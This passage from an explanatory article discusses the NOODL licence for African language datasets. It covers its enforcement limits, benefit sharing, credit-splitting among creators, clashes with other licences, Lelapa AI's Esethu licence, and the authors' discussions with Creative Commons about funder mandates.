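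Enforcement is a harder problem. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone sue them. An American company might also argue that US copyright law lets it train on the recordings without permission. Okorie and Omino propose that governments set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. That would help, but enforcement would then depend on governments rather than on the licence. Tarkowski adds that the licence needs a trusted institution to manage access. A provider can at least control downloads, but it does not need NOODL to do so. AfriVoices-KE is under CC BY, and its users still have to fill in a request form.

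Benefit sharing is central to the scheme but is its least finished part, and Tarkowski wanted more examples of how it would work. The licence leaves the benefit open so that each community can ask for what it needs, whether money, computing access or joint work. Okorie and Omino call for standard exchange conditions in future. But the duty is owed to the dataset provider, which may be a university, and Tarkowski notes that the licence does not require the provider to let the community decide. At a workshop reported in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, Omino argued for community ownership beyond mere consent and distinguished the communities that preserve a language from those that create a dataset. For DhoNam, the community could be either 59 speakers or several million.

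The team offers a tool for dividing credit among a dataset's creators. Okorie, writing on the IP blog The IPKat (2024), took the idea from songwriters, who use a "split sheet" to record each person's contribution and percentage of ownership. Contributors to a dataset can agree on their shares in the same way at the start, before there is any money to dispute.

Another complaint is that there are already too many licences. Okorie and Omino accept that theirs adds to the confusion, and suggest better guidance and tools for checking which licences are compatible. In the glossary project, Marivate and colleagues had to release one source, a hundred robotics terms, under a separate Creative Commons licence because its licensing conditions were incompatible with NOODL. They also expected institutions accustomed to Creative Commons to hesitate over an unfamiliar licence.

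Critics who accept unequal terms disagree about who should get the better ones. The research lab Lelapa AI argued for separating Africa from the rest of the world, because developing countries are unequal among themselves. Its Esethu licence, which NOODL inspired, opens a dataset to African commercial entities only, and any proceeds must pay for more data in the same language. That would exclude the Chinese company in the example, but also a small start-up in Bolivia. Others suggested separate terms for sectors such as health. Okorie and Omino reply that geography and income are only one option and that a sector-based licence may sometimes be more suitable. A threshold based on a company's revenue would be closer to their own argument, which is about resources, and to how Omino described the tiers in Johannesburg.

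NOODL does not help researchers whose funder has already chosen the licence. Omino said in Johannesburg that many grant agreements require CC0, which she called "another problem we need to solve". She and Okorie ask funders to let grantees choose from a range of open licences. Choice alone would probably not be enough, since Okorie found in her workshops that many language researchers were using open licences they did not fully understand.

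Okorie, Omino and Marivate raised the matter with Creative Commons in discussions that lasted about a year. In a summary published in February 2026, Creative Commons conceded that its licences cannot, by design, prevent extractive reuse once material is open, and that funders' mandates leave little room for communities to set their own terms. It had worked with major funders to standardise on CC BY or CC0, and the researchers asked it to use that influence to support alternatives such as NOODL where its own licences fall short. Creative Commons did not commit to this, but said it would continue the discussions through 2026.
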